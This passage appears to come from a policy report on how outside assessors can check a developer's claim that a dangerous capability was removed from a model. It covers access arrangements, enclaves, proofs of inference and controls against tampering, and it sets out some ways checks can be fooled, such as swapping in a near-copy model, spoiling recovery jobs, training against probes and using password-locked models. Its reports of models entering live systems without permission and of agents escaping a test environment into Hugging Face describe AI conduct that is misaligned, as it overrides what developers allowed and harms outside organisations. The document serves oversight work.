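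There is evidence that restricted models can reach the wrong people. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. An outside tester can also fail to contain a model without anyone intending harm. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had entered live systems without permission, affecting three organisations in total. All six runs took place in the environment of Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic.

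Both cases are serious, but they support restricting access more than refusing it. A model needs no internet connection to answer questions about tervane, so the developer can host the test on an isolated machine. It can also limit access to named people, record their queries, end their logins on a fixed date and delete the retrained models afterwards. Developers already vet some outsiders for access to less restricted models, as Anthropic does in its Cyber Verification Program. If a developer sells fine-tuning, its customers may already be able to recover the capability with much less supervision than an assessor would have.

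These measures cannot stop an authorised person from remembering a dangerous answer. To reduce that risk, software could grade most replies about real hazards so that few people read them, and recall tests could use harmless facts from the same documents. But testing harmless facts gives weaker evidence if the unlearning affected them differently from the dangerous material.

Findings can also leak, even from a check that uses only prompts. Anyone could immediately copy the filler text that defeated ELM, for example. Charnock and colleagues also warn that training files, methods for getting past safeguards and test transcripts could help attackers. The assessor can keep this material on the developer's systems, report scores without describing the method, and wait to publish a weakness until the developer has had time to fix it. The developer should not be able to suppress the result on the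 grounds that the method must stay secret.

### Trade secrets and the cost of an assessment

An assessor who works for several developers may carry ideas from one to another, even without copying any files. Staff who learn how one company filters its data could unconsciously use that knowledge when advising its rival. This risk is greatest with outside-the-box information, such as training records and unlearning methods. Developers cannot easily avoid it by choosing a different assessor, because few organisations are qualified.

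The closest recent example is a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed several developers' training methods. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. According to Fortune, the group that gained access to Mythos Preview used information from the breach to guess where the model was. The case shows how much damage a breach at a shared supplier can cause, but Mercor is not an assessor, and a hack is weak evidence about whether honest assessors pass on what they learn.

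The best protection is to give the assessor answers instead of documents. A search of the training data can show how often each of the 500 compounds appears without revealing where the developer got the texts. Training records can also contain personal data, which is another reason to return only search results. To interpret a probe, the assessor needs to know whether the developer trained the model against probes, but not the full unlearning recipe. The assessor can also assign separate teams to rival developers, though some general know-how will probably still leak, especially if the same senior people review every project.

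Developers may object to the staff time and delays involved in an assessment even when they trust the assessor's honesty. Engineers have to prepare the special versions of the model, supervise the testing and answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues point out that staff who know how to secure outside access may already be busy. Running the tests on the developer's premises protects the weights but adds to this work. A long assessment may also delay a release, or the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the version on sale.

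Standard contracts and a single contact person can save time, and the assessor can prepare its questions and training files on an earlier checkpoint. If a delay is still unavoidable, the developer can often release the model without the removal claim and add the claim once the tests are finished. That doesn't work when the release is safe only if the capability is gone. The test is then part of the safety decision, and delaying the release is reasonable.

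### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues tried to compare these risks systematically. They consulted 39 experts, including staff from leading developers, and rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps significantly, and a low rating means its contribution is limited or indirect. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and the evidence behind them ranges from real incidents to theoretical attacks.

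The table shows the ratings most relevant to a removal check. "Reconstruction" means learning enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one, and a dash means no rating was given.

| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Tampering | Real-world misuse | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, including logits | Medium | Low | – | Medium | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
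| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals carries the most risk, while queries and evaluation results carry the least. Their risk matrix doesn't separate handing over weights from running a test on them, so it may overstate the risk of recovery tests, which change the weights through fine-tuning. Its row for reading internals covers both weights and activations, and the high rating for theft refers to someone copying the weights. The high rating for tampering refers to poisoned training data, hidden triggers and disabled safeguards, which cannot reach the public if the developer runs the recovery test on a separate copy of the model and then deletes it. The high rating for misuse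 still applies, because the retrained copy may be dangerous while it exists.

They also found that stolen credentials, and access that continues after a project ends, make every other risk worse. An assessor who has a helpful-only model and is careless with passwords could therefore be more dangerous than one who reads activations on an isolated machine. Even when a test uses only queries, the developer should protect the assessor's accounts and close them promptly when the test ends.

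Hurel and colleagues found that developers decide on access case by case, with inconsistent security requirements and different terms for the same level of access. Their own report is also inconsistent, with six types of access in the summary, seven in a later chapter, and eight rows in the matrix. A developer could refuse "white-box access" because it fears losing the weights, when the assessor only wants to run a training job on the developer's servers. The assessor could avoid this misunderstanding by listing the operations it needs in the request.

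RUSI's first recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Google funded the project, so the recommendation does not come only from people who want more access. For a removal claim, it implies that a developer with a security objection should name the attack it fears and offer the narrowest arrangement that still allows the test. A developer that fears losing the weights can refuse to give the assessor a copy, but that fear does not justify refusing a recovery test on the developer's own machines.

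## Running deep checks without handing over the weights

To run deep checks without a copy of the weights, an assessor needs a way to use a machine that holds them and reason to believe that the machine ran the right checks on the right model.

### Interfaces and submitted jobs

The most limited arrangement is a research interface. The assessor sends a prompt and names an operation from an approved list, such as returning the activations at layer 24 for the last token of each answer option. The developer's server checks that the assessor is allowed to use the operation, runs it, logs it and returns the numbers.

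Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published research and interviewed researchers to find out what such an interface should offer. They recommend logits, control over sampling, supervised fine-tuning, families of related models, and versions that stay available after newer releases. An assessor could run a recovery test with this access if the family included a reference model and the checkpoint from before the unlearning. Their list leaves out activations and weights, which they considered too sensitive while methods for using them were immature. Probes therefore need a wider interface. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, point to projects such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers examine the internals of large models remotely.

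Bucknall and Trager also warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations can work out the approximate weights. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, so if the interface returns both lists, each token gives one equation for every row of the matrix. The main lists in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 numbers, so about that many varied tokens would be enough to solve for a matrix that takes them as input. Running PIR on all 500 compounds in the manual reveals much less, because it needs only 2,000 tokens and uses the activations between layers instead of the inputs and outputs of each matrix.

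Alternatively, the interface can return only probe scores. The assessor sends labelled questions, the server finds the recognition direction, and the assessor gets 86,000 scores (2,000 options at 43 layers) instead of about 300 million activations. The assessor then can't try a different readout on the same data and has to trust the server's arithmetic. The developer should also limit the number of probes, because scores from 3,584 sufficiently different probes on one token would reveal all of its activations.

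Some checks need operations that no list is likely to include, such as training a model to match an earlier checkpoint's activations. For these the assessor can submit code. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which the assessor has full access to a mock model and mock data:

1. The developer supplies the mock model, which uses the same file formats as the real one but has worthless weights.
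2. The assessor writes and debugs the test on it.
3. The developer's staff read the code to make sure it does not copy anything secret.
4. The code runs on the real model, on an isolated machine.
5. Staff compare the output with an agreed format and release it.

A job service can support almost any check that uses the weights, including pruning, added noise and gradient-guided prompts. A strict output format protects the weights from theft quite well. For example, a hundred scores, each a whole number from 0 to 100, can carry at most 83 bytes of hidden information, far too little to copy the weights. But the staff who run the service see the test beforehand, and the assessor must trust them to run it unaltered. Settings that work on a small mock model may fail on a large one, so the agreement should allow some trial runs.

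Developers and assessors will disagree about particular requests, and Casper and colleagues suggest a process for a developer to object and have somebody adjudicate.

### On-site rooms and observed runs

An assessor can also work in a room on the developer's premises, using a company machine that connects to the model but not to the internet. Phones stay outside, and staff inspect any file before it leaves. Casper and colleagues expect this to be more flexible and efficient than working through an interface. An assessor who sees the score jump after ten training examples can try five next, without waiting for approval of new code. The same room can hold the training records. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, have a longer-term version of this arrangement.

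Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work to remote access but say it is not currently feasible. They note that governments may see foreign inspectors as spies or a threat to sovereignty, and that AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which according to Casper and colleagues employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. These obstacles are a problem for compulsory international inspections, but much less so when a developer wants an outside body to confirm its removal claim. Tlaie and Farrell accept that voluntary visits are possible now.

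The cheapest option is for the developer's staff to run the assessor's script while the assessor watches, in person or over a shared screen. The assessor can make the run harder to fake by choosing the random seed just before it starts and typing a few new questions at the end. Watching protects well against improvised cheating but not against cheating prepared in advance, since a program called "train" may do something else. The on-site room has the same weakness, because the developer installed the software there too.

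### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs a program on data the machine's owner cannot read. It also provides attestation, which means that the chip calculates a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. For the chemistry manual:

1. The developer and the assessor agree on a test program, and both read its code.
2. An operator loads the program into the enclave, and the chip signs its fingerprint.
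3. Each side checks the signature and the fingerprint. Only then does the developer send the key that decrypts the weights, and the assessor the key that decrypts the questions.
4. The program runs, and only the agreed scores leave the enclave.

Neither the developer nor the auditor sees the other's secrets. Tinfoil (2026), which sells this kind of technology, calls the arrangement a verifiable clean room. In a removal check, keeping the questions secret also stops the developer from training the model against them.

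OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tested an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the pilot, which used Nvidia H100 chips and OpenMined's PySyft software to run an open model on a biology dataset that the institute hosted. Anthropic supplied the open model as a stand-in for its own. Tlaie and Farrell wrote in 2025 that enclaves were the most promising way to keep inputs private, but that nobody yet knew whether they could handle models with billions of weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a test on a proprietary model instead of a stand-in. Answering a set of questions is still simpler than retraining a large model many times across many chips. Developing these tools is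 also expensive, and Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a grant of $10.9 million over two years for the work.

With an enclave, the assessor has to trust the hardware instead of the developer's staff. According to Liang Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), this includes trusting the manufacturer's keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium chips fall outside the scheme Song discusses. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the H100's protection. If the enclave sits in the developer's own data centre, the people best placed to attempt such an attack work for the company under assessment, so a data centre that belongs to neither side would be safer.

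Homomorphic encryption would avoid this dependence on hardware by computing on data that stays encrypted, but Tlaie and Farrell judge it far from ready for modern language models.

| Arrangement | Checks it supports | What the assessor takes on trust | Main cost | Use on large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Log-probabilities, probes and recovery tests, if on the approved list | The server used the named model and returned true results | Building and securing the interface | Commercial fine-tuning; activations mainly on open models |
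| Job service | Almost all checks that use the weights | As above, and staff did not alter the code | Code review and a mock model | Commercial fine-tuning, without the customer's own code |
| On-site room | All, including searches of training data | The machine in the room runs what it appears to run | Travel and supervision | Little public record for removal checks |
| Observed run | Whatever the script contains | The screen shows what really happened | Staff time during the run | Little public record for removal checks |
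| Secure enclave | Questions so far; in principle, any agreed program | The chip and its manufacturer | Specialised software and hardware | A pilot with a stand-in; OpenMined's double-blind evaluation |

### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

In any of these arrangements, a developer could supply the wrong model. The most worrying substitute is a near copy of the model being sold. For example, a developer might submit a heavily unlearned version for testing and sell a lightly unlearned one that is better at ordinary chemistry.

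A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even a single weight changes. The developer records the hash of the deployed weights, and the assessor checks that the tested weights have the same hash. Tlaie and Farrell recommend checking hashes or digital signatures before an evaluation to prevent anyone from substituting a sanitised model.

A matching hash is only as reliable as the machine that calculates it. A developer could hash one file and load another, so the calculation should take place inside the enclave or in front of the assessor. Developers often convert weights to lower precision before serving them, which changes the hash. The assessor then needs hashes from before and after the conversion, and should watch the conversion or repeat it. Even then, a matching hash does not show which file the public servers load.

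To check whether the public product runs the model under test, the assessor can send the same questions to both. With random sampling off and the same system prompt and filters, the replies should nearly always match, although small arithmetic differences between machines can change a token when two are almost equally likely. A near copy would also match on most questions, so the set should include many about the manual.

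*TOPLOC* makes a more sensitive comparison by storing compact fingerprints of the activations, at 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its own tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. But Song points out that whoever checks the fingerprints needs the weights, the full prompt and the sampling seed. An outside assessor would therefore have to run the check in an enclave or on site. A light round of unlearning may also be harder to detect than a switch to a different model.

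### Proofs of inference

*Sable* (2026), a paper on one proof system, sorts evidence of which model produced a reply into four types: trusted hardware, re-execution by other parties, statistical fingerprints and cryptographic proofs. Only a cryptographic proof lets anyone check the reply later without having the weights or relying on anything beyond cryptographic assumptions.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. For each reply, its server then produces a zkSNARK, a proof that those weights generated the text. The proof is quick to check and reveals nothing about the weights.

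The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 then proves about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load. The only earlier proof of the same model was much slower, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

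These speeds are practical for a modest test. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a time of 221 to 226 seconds for a batch of 24 requests. Proving one full-length reply to each of the 500 questions would take 21 batches, or about 80 minutes on one chip. Proving 200 replies to each would take nearly 11 days, but the assessor could instead collect all 100,000 replies first and then demand proofs for a random 300. If all 300 pass, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that less than about 1 per cent of the replies came from another model.

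The assessor can use the same commitment to check the public product. If customers' replies and the assessor's test replies both come with valid proofs for that commitment, the same weights produced them. Constantin lists this among the uses Anthropic has in mind.

FlashProve has several limits for a removal check:

- A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, which rules out long many-shot prompts and test questions hidden in long conversations.
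- Song notes that it proves an integer version of the model, while production servers use floating-point arithmetic. The two can diverge on long texts, or when two tokens are almost tied, and an honest provider then can't produce a proof.
- The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove the protocol's security properties, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.
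- It proves replies, not training. It cannot show that a retrained model started from the committed weights or learned from the assessor's files. Each retrained model would also need its own commitment, so 80 of them would take 52 hours at Maverick's speed.

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, works with ordinary floating-point serving and checks only a random sample of the calculation. By default, it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, so it can catch a switch to a different model, which would make every part wrong. But RMU changes only a few layers, so a server that used the original weights in those layers and the unlearned model's weights everywhere else would probably stay below the threshold, and the model might produce the manual again. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the resources needed for a proof about 6.6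 times. Even a tenth could be too lenient if RMU changed three layers out of 40. Song has produced complete proofs only for models with up to 4 billion weights, which are much smaller than Maverick.

### Whether anybody altered the job

The right model can still give the wrong result if somebody changes the training data or the settings. The assessor can look for this with control jobs whose results are known in advance.

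Planted facts are the simplest control. If every training file contains a different invented melting point, the model from job 7 should be able to give the one from file 7 but not the one from file 8. This check can reveal skipped training, swapped files, and a single model returned twice. Another control is the password-locked model, which still contains the manual.

However, staff can recognise the locked control because they have to load a different model for it. They could run that job honestly and spoil the ones that start from the unlearned model. To guard against this, the assessor can choose some finished jobs at random and watch staff run them again with the same files and seed. The original and repeat scores should be nearly the same.

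To hide a recovered capability, staff would have to spoil every job that recovers it. If 10 of 20 jobs would have recovered it, four random reruns would include at least one spoiled job about 96 per cent of the time. If only one job would have, the chance falls to 20 per cent. Random reruns are therefore likely to expose tampering when many settings recover the capability, but likely to miss it when only one unusual setting does. The assessor should also rerun the settings that seemed most promising beforehand.

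### A recovery test on the developer's servers

Suppose the developer has applied a newer unlearning method to the 500-compound manual and makes the same claim of training resistance. The assessor prepares 20 training files within the agreed budget, again keeping 100 compounds for testing. Each file is used to train four models: the unlearned model, the reference model, the checkpoint from before unlearning, and the locked control. That makes 80 jobs of up to 500 steps each.

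1. The developer gives the assessor the hashes of the four models. The assessor gives the developer hashes of the test plan and the test questions, so that neither side can change anything later without the other noticing.
2. The assessor debugs the training script on a mock model, then uploads it with the 20 files. Each file contains its own invented melting point.
3. The developer's staff review the script and start the jobs on an isolated cluster. For each job, the system logs the hashes of the starting weights, the training file and the finished weights, along with the loss at every step.
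4. After the last job finishes, the assessor uploads the test questions. Staff could already work out which 100 compounds were missing from the files, but they could not train the models against the exact wording.
5. Grading software marks the replies. Staff check that the results table has the agreed format and release it with the logs.
6. The assessor picks four of the unlearned model's jobs at random, plus the most promising one, and watches the reruns. The developer then deletes the retrained models.

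The computing for all 80 jobs would cost about $320. A job of 500 steps, each using 64 examples of 100 tokens, processes 3.2 million tokens. If the model has 100 billion weights, this takes about 80 minutes on an H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed. All 80 jobs would take about 107 hours, at $3 an hour. Even if the computing cost were ten times higher, staff time would probably cost more.

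The released table might look like this, with each score taken from the best of the 20 attempts:

| Starting model | Test compounds correct | Planted facts learned | Ordinary chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 36% | 20 of 20 | 88% |
| Reference | 33% | 20 of 20 | 89% |
| Before unlearning | 70% | 20 of 20 | 90% |
| Locked control | 66% | 20 of 20 | 88% |

All the controls came out as they should, so the unlearned model's low score counts as evidence.

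The unlearned model beat the reference by 3 points, a gap that chance could easily explain. But with 100 test compounds, the 95 per cent margin on that gap is about 13 points either way, so the true gap could be as large as 16. That would mean about 43 per cent of the knowledge the unlearning was supposed to remove was still there. Holding out each fifth of the compounds in turn would take 400 jobs and reduce the margin to about 6 points.

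The assessor still has to trust that the logged hashes are genuine and that the public servers load the unlearned model. Calculating the hashes in an enclave would reduce how much the assessor has to trust the logs. To check the public servers, the assessor could compare replies about the manual or, if the developer supported it, ask for proofs of inference.

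## What access assessors are granted by law and contract

As of late 2026, an assessor almost always needs the developer's agreement to test whether a capability has been removed from a model. European rules partly support requests for access, while assessors in the United States and Britain depend mainly on contracts and voluntary commitments.

### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed rules are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code binds only developers that choose to sign it, and they can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act binds every developer that offers a model with "systemic risk" in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, over 400 times as many as each model in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code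 in 2025, but Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in another way.

Signatories to the Code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The Code allows 20 business days for most evaluations, which matches the four weeks an assessor should ask for in a removal check. Evaluators have often had much less time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

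The Code is vaguer about the kind of access. "Appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but the Code doesn't list what each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose reading these phrases as three access levels. The last column of the table applies their levels to the four removal claims.

| Level | Access | Phrase in the Code | When it might be suitable | Strongest removal claim it could test |
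|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with minimal information | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | Prompt-resistant, if it includes a helpful-only model |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with substantial information | "The state of the art" | A large jump in capability | Training-resistant, if it includes fine-tuning |
| AL3 | White-box, with comprehensive information | "More innovative" | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | Absent, if there is also a reference model |

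On this reading, a developer could satisfy the Code with AL1 and never allow a recovery test. The assessor's best argument for more access is that Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. This would apply when a developer says a model is safe to sell because it has lost a dangerous capability. However, the Commission has no duty to adopt these levels, which are a proposal by researchers. Charnock and colleagues also expect the standards to change over time.

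Under the Code, signatories answer to the regulator, and assessors have no access rights of their own. An assessor who gets only an ordinary account can therefore complain but cannot require the developer to provide a fine-tuning endpoint.

AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. For a claim of training resistance, that access has to include fine-tuning. AEF-1 is not law, but an assessor can ask to include this requirement in the contract.

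### Capability tests under earlier contracts

Before developers began inviting evaluators to work in their offices, OpenAI gave outside testers some of the access that a removal check needs. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes tests of GPT-5 in which biology and cybersecurity testers used versions with and without safety measures. Several organisations also read the model's raw reasoning, and a panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. With similar access, an assessor could test whether a capability is withheld or prompt-resistant.

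OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss, a family of models with public weights, to test whether an attacker could give them dangerous biological or cyber abilities. It did the training itself and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results over several weeks. Their comments led to changes in the final training. This is the nearest precedent in OpenAI's account for a recovery test.

OpenAI's reason was that few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise for large worst-case experiments. This argument is weaker for the chemistry manual, because all 80 training jobs would cost about $320 in computing on the developer's own servers.

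The contracts are stricter about publication. In the excerpts that OpenAI published, assessors need written approval before they publish anything, and the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential. A removal check depends on versions that the developer will never release, so if "violet" came back in a retrained copy, the contract could prevent the assessor from saying so. The assessor should therefore get permission in advance to publish the scores of every version tested.

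### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage from Amodei's essay.

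Anthropic has since announced several partners. The first was the consulting company Accenture, which will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That scope should be enough to verify a claim that a product withholds a capability, and perhaps a claim of prompt resistance. To verify a claim of training resistance or absence, the assessor would need specific permission to retrain the model.

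Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Anthropic provides equipment and workspace and can require some redactions.

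METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research and does not concern capability removal. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks from 12 August, before Amodei's pledge. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

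At 40 hours a week, that comes to about 1,100 hours, more than four times as many as the blue team had in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game. A team of this size could therefore probably check whether a capability has been removed, but it would need to test the model in addition to interviewing staff and reading company data.

Anthropic also names SecureBio among its evaluators. SecureBio has its own test of virology knowledge, so it would be a natural choice to check whether biological knowledge has been removed, though it too would need permission to retrain the model.

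Other bodies cannot get access to what METR saw just by asking for it. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about METR's redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, with details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

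| Assessor | Staffing and duration | Subject | What OpenAI opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire, which studies model internals | Interpretability researchers, in a continuing collaboration | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Model internals |
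| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only in outline | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Checkpoints to sample from, transcripts of training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | Approved staff for six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

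All four agreements concern alignment or monitoring, so none extends to verifying capability removal. Some of the assessors will still have much of what they would need to do so. Apollo Research, for example, will have checkpoints, training records and computing power for its own experiments. If the checkpoints included those from before and after an unlearning step, and OpenAI allowed retraining, Apollo would mainly lack a reference model and permission to test whether the capability had been removed.

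METR can sample from checkpoints and try to elicit misbehaviour, which is close to a test of prompt resistance. Goodfire's work on model internals could include probes for hidden knowledge. Transluce can run some of its own tests, but it could not test for training resistance with access to only queries and reasoning.

Apollo Research plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. A contract for a removal check should require the developer to confirm or deny employees' statements in writing, since an engineer might mention, for example, that the developer had trained the model to defeat probes.

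Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results for internal-only models. In a removal check, the same rule would keep the scores of the reference model and the earlier checkpoint unpublished. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can compare them with the public version. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of its findings.

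### The gap between the pledge and the contracts

Several critics argue that these agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If other employees approach its staff, OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation.

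OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors, but argues it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks it may satisfy a weaker promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

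The strongest evidence for the critics comes from the assessors. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". This account is second-hand, but Apollo Research had reportedly said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards. The pledge looks unmet so far, though the agreements may improve, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

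An assessor checking for capability removal should choose carefully which parts of employee access to negotiate for. A narrow right to retrain the model and publish the score would be more useful than broad permission to read Slack messages, though the messages might reveal a failed internal test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising such work around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. Its principles are for claims about scheming, but the approach would also suit a claim such as "the model has forgotten the manual".

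### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The embedded agreements are still a clear improvement on what outside investigators got after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only external investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

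The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, so they had less than black-box access to it. Records and interviews may be enough to reconstruct much of an incident, but an assessor on the same terms couldn't test even the weakest removal claim. A fixed list of questions would also be a problem, because if the first recovery test brought back two chapters of the manual, the assessor would need to investigate them without first negotiating an eighth question.

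Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the breach, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Capability removal is different because the claim is about the finished model.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not trigger this duty. A developer that found a supposedly removed capability in its model might not have to report it either, unless it involved one of those harms. Some federal bills would require audits of frontier developers, but assessors cannot rely on them unless they become law.

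### What government testers can get

Government tests of new models also seem to depend largely on cooperation, though governments may be better placed to demand access, particularly for real biological or chemical hazards that a private assessor may be unable to handle safely. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the administration had not released it, so assessors outside the process could not cite its terms.

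Later that month, a dispute arose over which government should test new models first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to hold back Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. Politico's unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

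The models' launch on 22 September is public knowledge. Reports of the request rely on unnamed sources, although a senior US official defended the request to Politico as standing policy for American companies' frontier models. Neither company had answered Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared. It is therefore safer to call this a reported delay than a confirmed refusal to let the institute test the models.

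In the letter of 4 December, White wrote that Anthropic valued its work with the institute on the safety and security of Anthropic's models and looked forward to continuing it. White did not specify whether the institute gets models before release. A developer that plans to rely on the institute for a removal check should therefore agree on a date with it and leave time for a US review beforehand.

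### Whether the assessors are independent

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and is too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Similar objections apply to other assessors, though they are more serious for some kinds of test than for others.

Payment is the easiest incentive to deal with. OpenAI's 2025 terms offered every outside assessor payment that did not depend on the result, and some assessors declined it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November report, according to Bot Mutiny, although it used free tokens. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and workspace. Declining payment removes the most direct financial incentive to please the developer, but an assessor whose reputation depends on access to a few companies still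 has a reason to avoid offending them.

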